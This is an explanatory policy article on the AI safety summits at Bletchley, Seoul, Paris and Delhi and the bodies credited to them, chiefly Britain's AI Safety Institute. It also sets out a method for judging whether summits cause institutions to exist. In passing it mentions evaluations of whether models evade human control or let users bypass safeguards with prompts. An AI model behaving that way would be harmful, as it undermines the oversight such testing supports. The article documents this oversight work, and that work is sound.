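# Institutions that came out of the 2023 and 2024 AI safety summits

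## Which institutions came out of the 2023 and 2024 AI safety summits?

Governments and commentators credit the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024 with several lasting institutions: the International AI Safety Report (the Report), a recurring review of the scientific evidence; an international network of government institutes that test AI; and some of those institutes, beginning with the British and American ones. At the two summits, governments, technology companies and researchers discussed the dangers of advanced AI. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and co-hosted the second, the AI Seoul Summit, with South Korea on 21 and 22 May 2024.

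Both meetings were mainly about *frontier AI*. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) uses the term for highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. By this definition, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now. The governments at Bletchley worried about people misusing such models, above all for cyberattacks and in biotechnology, and about humans losing control of them. They accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic".

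An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how well its safeguards hold. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists what Britain's institute tested for in its early evaluations: whether a model could help with a cyberattack, whether it had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, whether it could carry out sequences of actions on its own in ways people would struggle to control, and whether users could bypass its safeguards with prompts. When an outside body runs such tests before the developer releases the model, this is usually called pre-deployment testing.

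### Bletchley, November 2023

About 150 people took part in the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop national policies that would include testing tools and public-sector expertise, to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research", and to meet again in 2024. The declaration did not establish any institution, and its text includes no budget, no secretariat and no mention of a safety institute.

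On the second day, the countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. As host, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. Under the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Bengio and a group of academics were to summarise existing research, make no policy recommendations, and publish before the next summit. Representatives of the participating countries would sit on an advisory panel, and Britain would supply the secretariat.

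The other decision concerned testing, and fewer governments took part in it. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) and the European Union, but not China. It also lists companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in their own capacity to test models, and the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. Britain presented its new AI Safety Institute as its contribution.

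According to the chair's summary, some participants proposed going much further by making the companies' voluntary promises legally binding, presuming a model dangerous until its developer shows otherwise, and letting governments test models during training. The participants put off all three proposals to later meetings. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a commentary for the London think tank the Institute for Government, Gill still called the result a success for Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. Gill wrote that two weeks earlier, what the summit achieved would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible.

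### Seoul, May 2024

At the second summit, heads of government met by video on 21 May, and ministers met in person in Seoul the next day. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the meeting a "mini summit" and notes that attendance and news coverage both fell. Bengio's group had an interim version of its report ready for the opening.

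The participants adopted three texts, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed a longer Ministerial Statement. Separately, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models.

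China sent a delegation but signed neither the declaration nor the ministerial text. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* could not establish why, but suggested that Beijing may have been reluctant to endorse arrangements it regards as Western-centred. The ten countries that signed with the European Union on 21 May were the same ten that had joined the testing session at Bletchley in November 2023, without China. The network later grew from this group.

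The annex matters most for the institutions, but its wording is tentative. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the signatories "articulate our shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and say their next steps "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building evaluations together. They set no launch date or budget and did not say who would belong. The British announcement of the same day was worded more strongly. According to UKTIN, a British telecoms innovation body that relayed it, the agreement "committed nations to work together to launch" a network. Brookings also describes the signatories as committed to creating one, though they had signed only a statement of intent and had yet to build the network.

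The Seoul signatories were even more cautious about national institutes. They supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand them, but signing did not oblige any government to found one.

### What an AI safety institute is

Araujo and colleagues wrote their study in October 2024, when the first AI safety institutes were less than a year old. They treated the British, American and Japanese institutes as the "first wave" and looked for what the three had in common.

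All three institutes are technical bodies inside government. Britain's is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the American one is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Japan's is part of an agency under the economy ministry. Being inside government probably helps an institute negotiate access to companies' unreleased models, and it may give the institute access to sensitive information held by other agencies. Researchers do the central work, and the British and American institutes hired well-known ones early, including Paul Christiano, who pioneered training language models on human feedback. Both were small in 2024, when the American institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million, and Britain's had dozens of researchers and around £100 million.

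None of the three has regulatory powers. They cannot order a company to hand over a model, block a release or impose a fine, so their testing depends on developers' consent. Araujo and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a body without such powers avoids much bureaucracy and political friction, but they also report the worry that closeness to industry could make an institute less impartial. The institutes deal only with the safety of advanced AI and leave the rest of AI policy to other departments. Some critics thought this focus too specialised, and others thought the institutes duplicated the work of existing standards bodies.

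The number of AI safety institutes depends on how one defines them. Araujo and colleagues found seven jurisdictions with something like a safety institute but put only three in the first wave. The European Union's AI Office has a safety unit and represents the EU among the institutes, but it is a regulator with powers under the AI Act. Singapore gave the role of safety institute to its Digital Trust Centre, which received its set-up funding in 2022, before anyone had proposed a summit. A Chinese AI Safety Network also existed by 2024, but Araujo and colleagues could find little government involvement in it.

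### How each body is linked to a summit

The International AI Safety Report has the most direct link to the summits. As host of the Bletchley summit, Britain commissioned it there with the backing of the other governments present, and the first version was due by the next summit.

Governments agreed on the ambition to form the network at Seoul in May 2024, stating it in one sentence of an annex. Officials then had to set up the organisation before its members first met in San Francisco that November.

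The national institutes are the least directly tied to the summits, because governments announced them around the time of the summits but no summit decision required them. Britain launched its institute at Bletchley, but it grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced in April 2023. The United States announced its own in the same week as the Bletchley summit, and Gill mentions that this set off a debate about whether it had upstaged Britain. Japan founded an institute in February 2024, between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Canada had set aside C$50 million for one by April 2024, and South Korea had announced plans for its own by the time CSIS reviewed the Seoul summit.

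Several of these bodies have since changed their names, so older documents can confuse.

| Original name | Date | Link to a summit | Name in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "State of the Science" report | Commissioned 2 November 2023 | Commissioned at Bletchley | International AI Safety Report |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Agreed 21 May 2024, first met November 2024 | Agreed at Seoul, launched later | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
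| AI Safety Institute (Britain) | Launched 2 November 2023 | Announced at Bletchley | AI Security Institute (AISI) |
| US AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2023 | Announced in the week of Bletchley | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

The American institute has had three names in three years. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By 8 November the Associated Press was using the present name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI),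 in a story PBS News published as *AP sources* (2026). The institute's own page on the NIST website has the new name as its title but still lists an assessment of a Chinese model under the old initials.

Of the four bodies in the table, only the Report still has "safety" in its name.

### Paris and Delhi

The summits moved in the same direction. The South Korean hosts had already put "innovation" and "inclusivity" beside safety on the Seoul agenda. France, which held the next meeting in Paris in February 2025, renamed it the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, that the organisers put discussion of the newly finished Report in a back room and that sessions on security threats took place in nearby hotels. The American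 vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh was writing as a disappointed supporter of the Bletchley agenda, but the signatures support his view that consensus had been lost. Business Standard reported that fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the text did too little on global governance and national security.

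India held the fourth summit in Delhi in February 2026 and won back the absentees. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers, including the United States, China and Britain. They agreed on seven themes, most of them about access, skills, science and growth. One theme is "Secure and Trusted AI", but the declaration never uses the word "safety". Companies again made voluntary promises, this time to publish data on how people use their systems and to test them better in under-represented languages. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk. Brakel said that participants had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome.

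The bodies have outlasted the agenda that surrounded their founding, which leaves the questions of whether each would exist without the summits and what each had done by December 2026. Much of the published credit given to the summits comes from people with a stake in the answer to the first question. The British government has promoted its own summit throughout. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) attributes the Report to the summits' "unique format", and its co-authors include Bengio, who chairs the Report. Brookings, which has less of a stake, called the institutes the most concrete outcome of the process so far, but that doesn't show that they depended on the summits. Araujo and colleagues think that the run-up to Bletchley heavily influenced all three first-wave institutes, but they write that explaining why the institutes emerged at all is beyond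 the scope of their study.

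## How could one tell whether a summit caused an institution to exist?

Saying that a summit caused an institution to exist is a claim about what would have happened without the summit, which social scientists call the *counterfactual*. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so one has to infer it from indirect evidence, and every kind of indirect evidence can mislead.

A summit can change four things about an institution: whether it exists, when it starts, what form it takes (its mandate, budget, staff and powers) and who joins it. If a government was going to open a small office in three years, but opens a large one now because it is hosting a summit, then the summit changed when the office started and how large it is, but not whether it would exist.

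### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, governments set up a body at a summit, and it produces ten reports a year. Without the summit, there is a 70% chance that they would have set up the same body a year later and a 30% chance that they would never have set it up.

The body has produced 30 reports in three years. Without the summit it would have had at most two years to work, enough for 20 reports. Multiplying those 20 by the 70% chance gives an expected 14. The other 16, or 53% of the total, can be attributed to the summit.

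More generally, if *p* is the chance that the body would have existed without the summit, *d* is how many years later it would then have started, and *T* is the number of years since it actually started (at least as long as *d*), the summit's share of the body's work is 1 − *p*(*T* − *d*)/*T*.

| Years since the start | Reports with the summit | Expected reports without it | Summit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
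| 1 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 30 | 14 | 53% |
| 10 | 100 | 63 | 37% |

Suppose an institution publishes ten reports a year, and that without the summit there was a 70% chance it would have been founded a year later and a 30% chance it would never have existed. The head start then accounts for seven reports (70% of ten) however long the institution lasts, and the chance that it would never have existed accounts for three more each year. Total output grows by ten a year, so the summit's share falls towards 30%, and the summit will look more important after a year or two than after ten.

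In real cases the 70% is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. With a 50% chance, the summit's share after three years would be 67%, and with a 90% chance it would be 40%. The body's form matters about as much. If the later version had half the budget and wrote half as many reports, the summit's share would be 77% at the original 70% chance. The shares of different causes can also add up to more than 100%, because if a body needed both a summit and a determined minister, the method gives each of them credit for all of its work.

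### Five kinds of evidence, tried on the Nuclear Security Summits

President Barack Obama called for a summit on nuclear security in a speech in Prague in April 2009. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. The summits aimed to keep highly enriched uranium and plutonium away from terrorists. Governments made individual promises, known as "house gifts", and from 2012 groups of governments also made joint ones, known as "gift baskets". The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* counts 13 baskets in Seoul, 14 in The Hague and 21 at the last summit. A willing group could agree a basket without the rest. Several governments also promised "centres of excellence" to train people such as power-plant staff and border officials in nuclear security.

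The best evidence is usually what governments had decided or funded before anyone called the summit. *An Assessment of the Nuclear Security Centers of Excellence* (Heyes, 2012) found many forerunners of the nuclear security centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had six similar support centres and planned seven more. According to *Nuclear Security Centers of Excellence in Asia* (Constantin, Newman and Isaacs, 2017), Japan's atomic energy agency had run a nonproliferation technology centre since 2005. The nuclear security summit may therefore have affected the form and timing of Japan's new centre more than its existence.

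But governments sometimes drop plans, so an earlier announcement doesn't prove that an institution would have existed without a summit. Britain announced a nuclear centre of excellence in 2009 and withdrew the money after a change of government in 2010. If a summit had rescued that centre, critics could have pointed to the 2009 announcement and said that it was coming anyway. Dates can also be hard to establish. Heyes lists South Korea's centre among those announced before the 2010 summit, while Constantin and colleagues date the announcement to September 2010, five months after it. *Good Practices and Outcomes of the Asia Regional Network* (Naoi, Lee and colleagues, 2020), written partly by staff of the centres, places the commitment at the summit. Each date would support a different conclusion about the summit's effect. The date when the host called the summit also matters, since anything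 a government announced in the year between the call in Prague and the summit in Washington may have been preparation for it.

Announcements tend to cluster around a summit. South Korea's nuclear security centre opened in February or March 2014, about when leaders met in The Hague, and China's opened in March 2016, the month of the last Washington nuclear security summit. Clustering is good evidence that a summit affected the timing, but governments also save up news they would have had anyway. The NZ Herald reported that Obama listed Chile's surrender of its entire stock of highly enriched uranium among the results of the 2010 summit, although Chile had already completed it. Chile may have hurried to finish in time, in which case the summit deserves some credit for the date.

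Comparing countries that attended a summit with countries that did not can mislead, because organisers do not invite countries at random. Laura Holgate, the White House official who led preparations for the Nuclear Security Summits, told NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit) that the organisers had looked for a mix of regions and of large and small nuclear programmes. She later wrote in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that the countries they chose held more than 98% of the world's weapons-usable material. Most of the others had nothing to give up, so comparing how much uranium each group surrendered would be meaningless. Treaties allow a fairer comparison, because any country can ratify one. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) credits the summits with speeding up ratifications of the main treaty on protecting nuclear material, including by countries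 that did not attend. If that is right, comparing the two groups would understate the summits' effect. But if the countries that did not attend would have ratified anyway, those that attended might have too.

One can also compare what countries did during the nuclear security summits with what they did afterward. Neakrase reports that 15 countries gave up their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material during the summit years, and that only two have done so since 2016. This suggests that the summits helped, though the easiest cases probably went first. Holgate (2025) writes in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* that the countries still holding weapons-usable uranium have political or technical reasons for keeping it.

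Insiders know things that no public document records. Holgate says many house gifts followed long lobbying by American embassies and senior officials, who offered technical help or encouragement. That is direct evidence of cause and effect, but Holgate stands to gain credit from it. Insiders also count commitments. The White House's *Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) reports over 260 national commitments for the first three summits, more than three-quarters of them implemented, and Holgate puts commitments and "institutional achievements" across all four at 935. Neither figure shows what governments would have done without the summits. Assessments of the AI summits can also come from people with credit to gain. The memo by Velasco and colleagues calls the earlier AI summits a success, and organisers of those summits took part in the workshop behind it. Insiders are more convincing when they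 admit failure, as Holgate did in 2025.

By then much of what the summits had left behind was inactive. The Nuclear Security Contact Group was meant to keep senior officials meeting after 2016, and A. S. Gill (2020) called it the most noteworthy vehicle for follow-up in *Coming Full Circle*, a chapter of a history of the summits. Five years later Holgate described it as "moribund". Eleven joint pledges had become IAEA documents open to any member. Holgate found most of them dormant, and only the one on insider threats had attracted new countries in the previous five years. Neakrase is a little more positive and counts three that still produce results. Holgate also reports that an unnamed former host has said its focus on nuclear security is over.

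The training centres lasted better. Japan's centre had given 264 courses to 6,940 people by November 2025, according to Inoue (2025), in *JAEA/ISCN Activity Report*, and had merged that April with an older training centre. Survival after the host loses interest is evidence that a body has its own support, but bodies that never needed a summit survive too. The World Institute for Nuclear Security, which Holgate calls a bright spot, was founded in 2008, before the summits began. Some of the summits' most durable results, such as countries giving up their uranium, left no institution because none was needed to maintain them.

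Heyes concluded that many of the centres came largely from IAEA, European Commission and American government programmes. Heyes also thought it premature to call new training centres "centres of excellence", a label that suggested "nothing more than a political sound bite". A workshop report by the Stanley Center, which had published Heyes, called the centres one of the summits' biggest legacies. Both views can be right if the summits mainly gave existing programmes more money and attention. China's centre is perhaps the most likely to owe its existence to the summits. China announced it at the 2010 summit and signed a cost-sharing agreement with the US Department of Energy nine months later, though the department might have offered the same deal without a summit.

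### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, is an easier case because it had an obvious predecessor. The G7 countries created the Financial Stability Forum in early 1999, after the financial crisis of 1997–98. Leaders of the G20, a larger group of major economies, turned the Forum into the Board at their London summit in April 2009. They endorsed the Board's charter in Pittsburgh that September (The Global Treasurer, *G20 Endorses FSB's Charter to Promote Financial Stability*, 2009).

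The Forum had played a minor part for most of its life. Helleiner (2010), in *What Role for the New Financial Stability Board?*, describes how that changed before any G20 leaders' summit. In October 2007 G7 finance officials asked the Forum to draw up a plan for regulatory reform, and it published a detailed one in April 2008. When G20 leaders first met that November, their list of reforms followed the Forum's plan very closely. G20 summits later reshaped the Forum, but it had already influenced the first summit's agenda.

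The summits' clearest effect was on who joined. In ten years the Forum had grown only from the G7 to 12 jurisdictions. At their first meeting the G20 leaders said it must expand "urgently", and the Board began with 24 jurisdictions, including new members China, Brazil and India, plus the European Commission. According to the official notice from the Bank for International Settlements, *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009), the Board also gained a full-time secretary general and a larger staff, and its members promised to implement international standards and undergo periodic peer reviews. Membership of the Forum had carried no obligations. Helleiner doubted how much the new obligations mattered, since the charter created no legal duties and the Board could hardly expel a member without that member's consent.

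Even here, the financial crisis was a cause alongside the summits, and it was also the reason leaders were meeting. Helleiner writes that American officials were under pressure to tighten regulation at home and wanted other countries to do the same so that American firms would not lose business. Developing countries wanted representation and better supervision of American and European markets. Both motives would have existed without a leaders' meeting, and finance ministers might well have strengthened the Forum themselves, but they seem less likely to have doubled its membership within months.

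Helleiner judged in 2010 that the Board was "clearly here to stay", and it was still publishing reports in October 2026. Compliance has been weaker, as Helleiner feared. A review that began in 2025 found that members had slowed down in carrying out the agreed reforms (FSB 2026). South Africa requested the review as president of the G20, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*. The Board therefore still has a political patron, whereas the nuclear bodies lost theirs when the summits ended in 2016.

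### Do summits only relabel existing plans?

In *Controlling Nuclear Materials Worldwide*, remarks made the day after the 2010 nuclear summit, Christopher Ford (2010) accused the White House of presenting as new a policy that it had inherited from the Bush and Clinton administrations. He argued that the world already had plans for preventing nuclear terrorism. The American and Russian presidents had announced a Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism in 2006, and 77 countries had joined it by February 2010. A binding United Nations Security Council resolution already required every state to secure nuclear materials. Ford thought the real difficulty was that governments did too little once their leaders had gone home.

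Holgate agrees with much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. Holgate writes that officials already understood what to do about nuclear security but lacked "the political will to take hard and often expensive decisions". A summit can help by giving a leader a deadline for having something to announce and an audience that will notice if there is nothing. Officials whose plan has gone unfunded for years can then ask for the money with the leader's backing. Ford conceded part of this point, saying that leaders might feel pressure to produce results before the second summit, due in 2012.

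Budgets are the best way to choose between these views. If a summit merely relabels existing plans, their money and staff should already be in place when the host calls it. Plans that had no money should get it between the call and the meeting, or soon afterwards, if the deadline matters. The American government did put about $30 million towards the new centres in China and India, by Heyes's estimate. But in the week of the 2014 summit, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Summit Showed Continued Commitment to Global Security, Questions Remain* (2014) noted that recent budget cuts by the United States, which had started the summits and was due to host the next one, raised doubts about whether action would match the rhetoric.

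## Would Britain's institute have existed without the Bletchley summit?

Britain would probably have set up a similar institute without the summit. When delegates arrived at Bletchley, it already had a government team preparing to test frontier models, and on 2 November 2023 ministers turned that team into the AI Safety Institute. It is less clear whether the team would have focused on testing without the summit. Ministers had announced it that spring mainly to help Britain build and use AI, and they moved it towards testing while they were planning the summit.

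### The taskforce before the summit

Ministers first mentioned a Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023, in an update to Britain's foreign and defence policy, and on 24 April they gave it £100 million. Foundation models are general-purpose systems trained on huge amounts of data, such as those behind ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was for model infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, and ministers expected the first trials within six months. Safety was part of the plan, and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called it the greatest capability Britain could develop. But the announcement contained nothing about testing companies' unreleased models or holding a summit.

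The testing job seems to date from a meeting in Downing Street in May. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak invited the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to the summit he was planning, and got them to agree that the taskforce could test their models before release. The account relies partly on two unnamed people, who recalled Sunak asking why the three men had signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The dates make this recollection awkward, because TIME puts the meeting about three weeks before a speech Sunak gave in mid-June, while the government dates the statement to the week before 7 June, after the meeting. The three may have signed before publication, or the sources may have merged two conversations.

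Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, six weeks after the taskforce got its money. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* lists the taskforce as one reason Britain was well placed to host, along with the size of its AI industry and its freedom from EU rules.

On 18 June Sunak made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chair of the taskforce. By then its priorities had shifted. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, a key focus for the coming months would be safety research "in the run up to the first global summit on AI safety".

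When Hogarth started, the department responsible for the taskforce employed one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to join. Hogarth told a House of Lords inquiry on 12 September that Sunak had instructed him to build a research team quickly, so that the government could work out what guardrails the technology needed (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). After 11 weeks he had hired ten experts, although private employers were offering them ten times the pay. Most of the spending by then had gone on recruitment.

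Five days before that hearing, ministers had renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. They told Parliament that the new name reflected its role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). Ministers kept the April aims, and the same statement still lists AI for public services among the taskforce's jobs. When Baroness Harding, a committee member, asked Hogarth whether the taskforce now cared only about risks, he replied that it would deal with national security first and the opportunities later.

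The summit gave all this a deadline. In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) told potential recruits that the summit was eight weeks away and called this "a critical moment to influence AI Safety". It had signed up ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, to work with it on assessing risks before the summit. Sunak released Ollie Ilott, who had led the domestic side of his private office, to become the taskforce's director. Matt Clifford, who had advised on setting up the taskforce and was now Sunak's representative for the summit, became vice-chair of its advisory board. Ministers said the aim was to unite the taskforce's work with the summit preparations.

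In its second progress report, published on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) claimed 150 years of combined research experience, up from three in June and 50 in early September. The measure is crude, since one professor can add as many years as several recent graduates, but the team had clearly grown fast. It had 11 partner organisations and was about to show summit delegates its first results, in ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of control and unpredictable progress.

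### What changed at the launch

Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, before the summit began. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) presented it as the next step after the taskforce, and said it was possible "because of the unique steps we've already taken". He discussed the summit later in the speech, as a separate part of the plan.

| | April 2023 | 30 October 2023 | 2 November 2023 |
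|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Foundation Model Taskforce | Frontier AI Taskforce | AI Safety Institute |
| Main work | Building and adopting AI safely | Evaluating the risks of frontier AI, with other uses to follow | Evaluations, safety research and sharing information |
| Chair | None yet | Ian Hogarth | Ian Hogarth |
| Researchers | One in the department when Hogarth arrived in June | A team with 150 years' combined experience | The same team |
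| Money | £100 million to start | The same £100 million | The 2024–25 level every year to the end of the decade, if still needed |

Formally, the launch changed the team very little. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the institute "an evolution" of the taskforce. The chair and the advisory board stayed, and the researchers became the core of the new body. In April, the taskforce's main purposes had been to find uses for AI in public services and to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities, but ministers now left both with the department. The institute kept the part of the taskforce's work that had developed alongside the preparations for the summit.

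The launch mainly extended the taskforce's life. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the taskforce as moving to "a permanent footing". This promise was weaker than it sounds, because the money would continue only if the institute could show that it still needed that much public funding, and the founding paper doesn't state the amount. Sunak had set up the institute without legislation, so a later government could close it the same way.

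The institute also got a public description of its job, which was to test new models before and after release so that Britain would not be surprised by sudden advances. It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. The summit itself gave the institute one new task, housing the secretariat for Bengio's report.

The institute also started with foreign partners. Britain had agreed to work on testing with the new American institute and with Singapore's government. Britain and Singapore had already signed agreements on emerging technologies and on data earlier in 2023, so this one might have come about without the summit. Canada and Japan welcomed the institute, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such endorsements were easy to give, and Germany's government went only as far as "interestedly taking notice" of the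 institute's foundation. They may still have helped, because the institute depended on companies' consent. The companies had promised access to the taskforce that preceded it, and ministers still had to ask them to extend that access to the institute.

### What the people involved have said

Henry de Zoete, the prime minister's adviser on AI in 2023 and 2024, led both the establishment of the institute and the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's official biography, *Henry De Zoete*. He is now the institute's director. The technology news site UKTN reported his appointment in August 2026, when he replaced an interim director who was returning to the intelligence agency GCHQ (*AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*). Because one adviser led both projects, Downing Street probably planned them together, but that doesn't show that the institute was meant to result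 from the summit, or that de Zoete would have dropped it if the summit had fallen through.

The institute's new chief strategy officer also worked on the taskforce, as its head of safety. The UK government's official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, describes the taskforce becoming the institute "at the 2023 Bletchley Summit", which implies a change of status rather than the creation of a new body.

The institute's leaders told a different story on its first anniversary. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, begin with world leaders gathering at Bletchley and warning of catastrophic harm, then write that the British government "responded by launching the world's first AI Safety Institute". They leave out the taskforce, although Ilott had directed it and Leung had joined it in October 2023. They also get the order of events wrong, because Sunak had announced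 the institute before the leaders met. An anniversary post is bound to simplify, but given the dates, this one credits the summit with too much.

Sunak instead credited the institutes with helping the summit succeed. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) told delegates at Bletchley that their agreement on testing was "made possible by" the British and American decisions to set up institutes. He had an obvious interest in presenting Britain as the leader, but the logic is sound, since governments could hardly have promised to test models if none of them had staff to do it.

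Hogarth's remarks to the Lords are probably more useful than any of these, because he made them six weeks before the announcement, when he had no public decision to defend. He said he would be satisfied if, at "the end of this project", people in Britain felt safer and saw some benefit in daily life. That suggests he then expected the taskforce to end, unless he meant only his own time as its unpaid chair.

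### Created, made permanent, or there first?

The dates are the strongest evidence against the claim that the summit created the institute. Britain had funded the team that became the institute before it announced the summit, and Sunak could rename the team without any other government's agreement. Gill lists the permanent institute among the summit's concrete results. That is fair if the list means what Sunak could point to afterwards, but delegates did not negotiate the institute's creation.

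The taskforce came before the summit and helped with it. It supplied the demonstrations, and its officials worked with the summit team on visits and talks with more than 30 countries beforehand. But only the April version of the taskforce, with its trials in public services, came first. The version that mattered at Bletchley took shape in the same months as the summit, under some of the same people. The taskforce's help also doesn't show that Britain needed it to hold a summit, since a declaration on the risks of AI required diplomats more than researchers.

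The evidence best supports the view that the summit helped turn a team for adopting AI into one for testing it, and later helped make that temporary team permanent. Both changes concern form and timing, and both could have happened without a summit. Sunak was already worried enough in May to raise the risks with the companies himself, and hundreds of AI experts signed their warning about extinction soon afterwards. Those worries could have led to both a summit and a testing team without either causing the other. However, the summit gave ministers a deadline for having something to announce, and it gave Hogarth a way to recruit people he could not afford.

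It is also unclear how temporary the taskforce was. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who gave evidence alongside Hogarth, described the £100 million as an investment over five years. If that is right, the taskforce had money until about 2028 and was in no danger of closing in 2023. The April announcement sets no end date and calls the sum "initial". Lawrence also asked why the Ministry of Defence was not doing this work, and suspected that much of it was already going on in the security world. So even without Hogarth's team, some part of the British state would probably have started testing whether AI models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, perhaps in secret and with fewer researchers from the AI companies.

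The institute's permanence may have mattered most in July 2024, when Sunak lost a general election. The next government could easily have cut a taskforce so closely tied to one prime minister, just as Britain's planned nuclear centre was cut in 2010. The institute survived, and by that November the Labour government was planning to give it a basis in law. But Labour had promised in its campaign to regulate the companies building the most powerful models, so it had its own reasons to keep people who understood those models. The launch at Bletchley probably made the institute less likely to be cut, though perhaps not by much.

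The missing evidence is mostly about a few weeks in the autumn of 2023. The speeches and launch documents do not show when Sunak decided to make the team permanent, or what ministers had intended to do with it once the first £100 million ran out. Official advice to Sunak and the Treasury's approval of the later funding would show both. If officials were already planning a long-lived testing body in the spring, the summit did little more than provide an occasion to launch it. If the idea first appears in September or October, in papers about what to announce at Bletchley, the summit deserves much more of the credit. Clifford and de Zoete, who both worked on the taskforce and the summit, should know when the planning began.

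## How do institutes without legal powers get to test AI models?

The institutes negotiate access with developers, who decide how much to show them. By 2025 the British and American institutes were testing systems from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, in some cases with safeguards switched off and internal company documents to guide the tests. Outsiders know much less about which models the institutes never saw, or what developers did with most of the findings.

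### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

Ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, joined the testing session on 2 November 2023, including smaller developers such as Inflection AI and Mistral AI. According to the UK government's record, the companies and governments agreed that it was important to work together to test the next generation of models, and that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. Governments accepted an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". They also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so safely.

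The statement gave the role of testing a model first to the country where it is developed. For most of the leading companies that was the United States, so Britain had a weak claim to test the models that worried it most, although the text left every government free to protect its own citizens. The statement set no deadline for providing a model and did not specify what form access would take or what would happen if a test went badly.

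Ministers described it in stronger terms. The UK government said it was moving away from leaving the safety of frontier models "solely with the companies". Donelan told a committee of MPs that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", according to the UK Parliament transcript.

### Complaints from both sides

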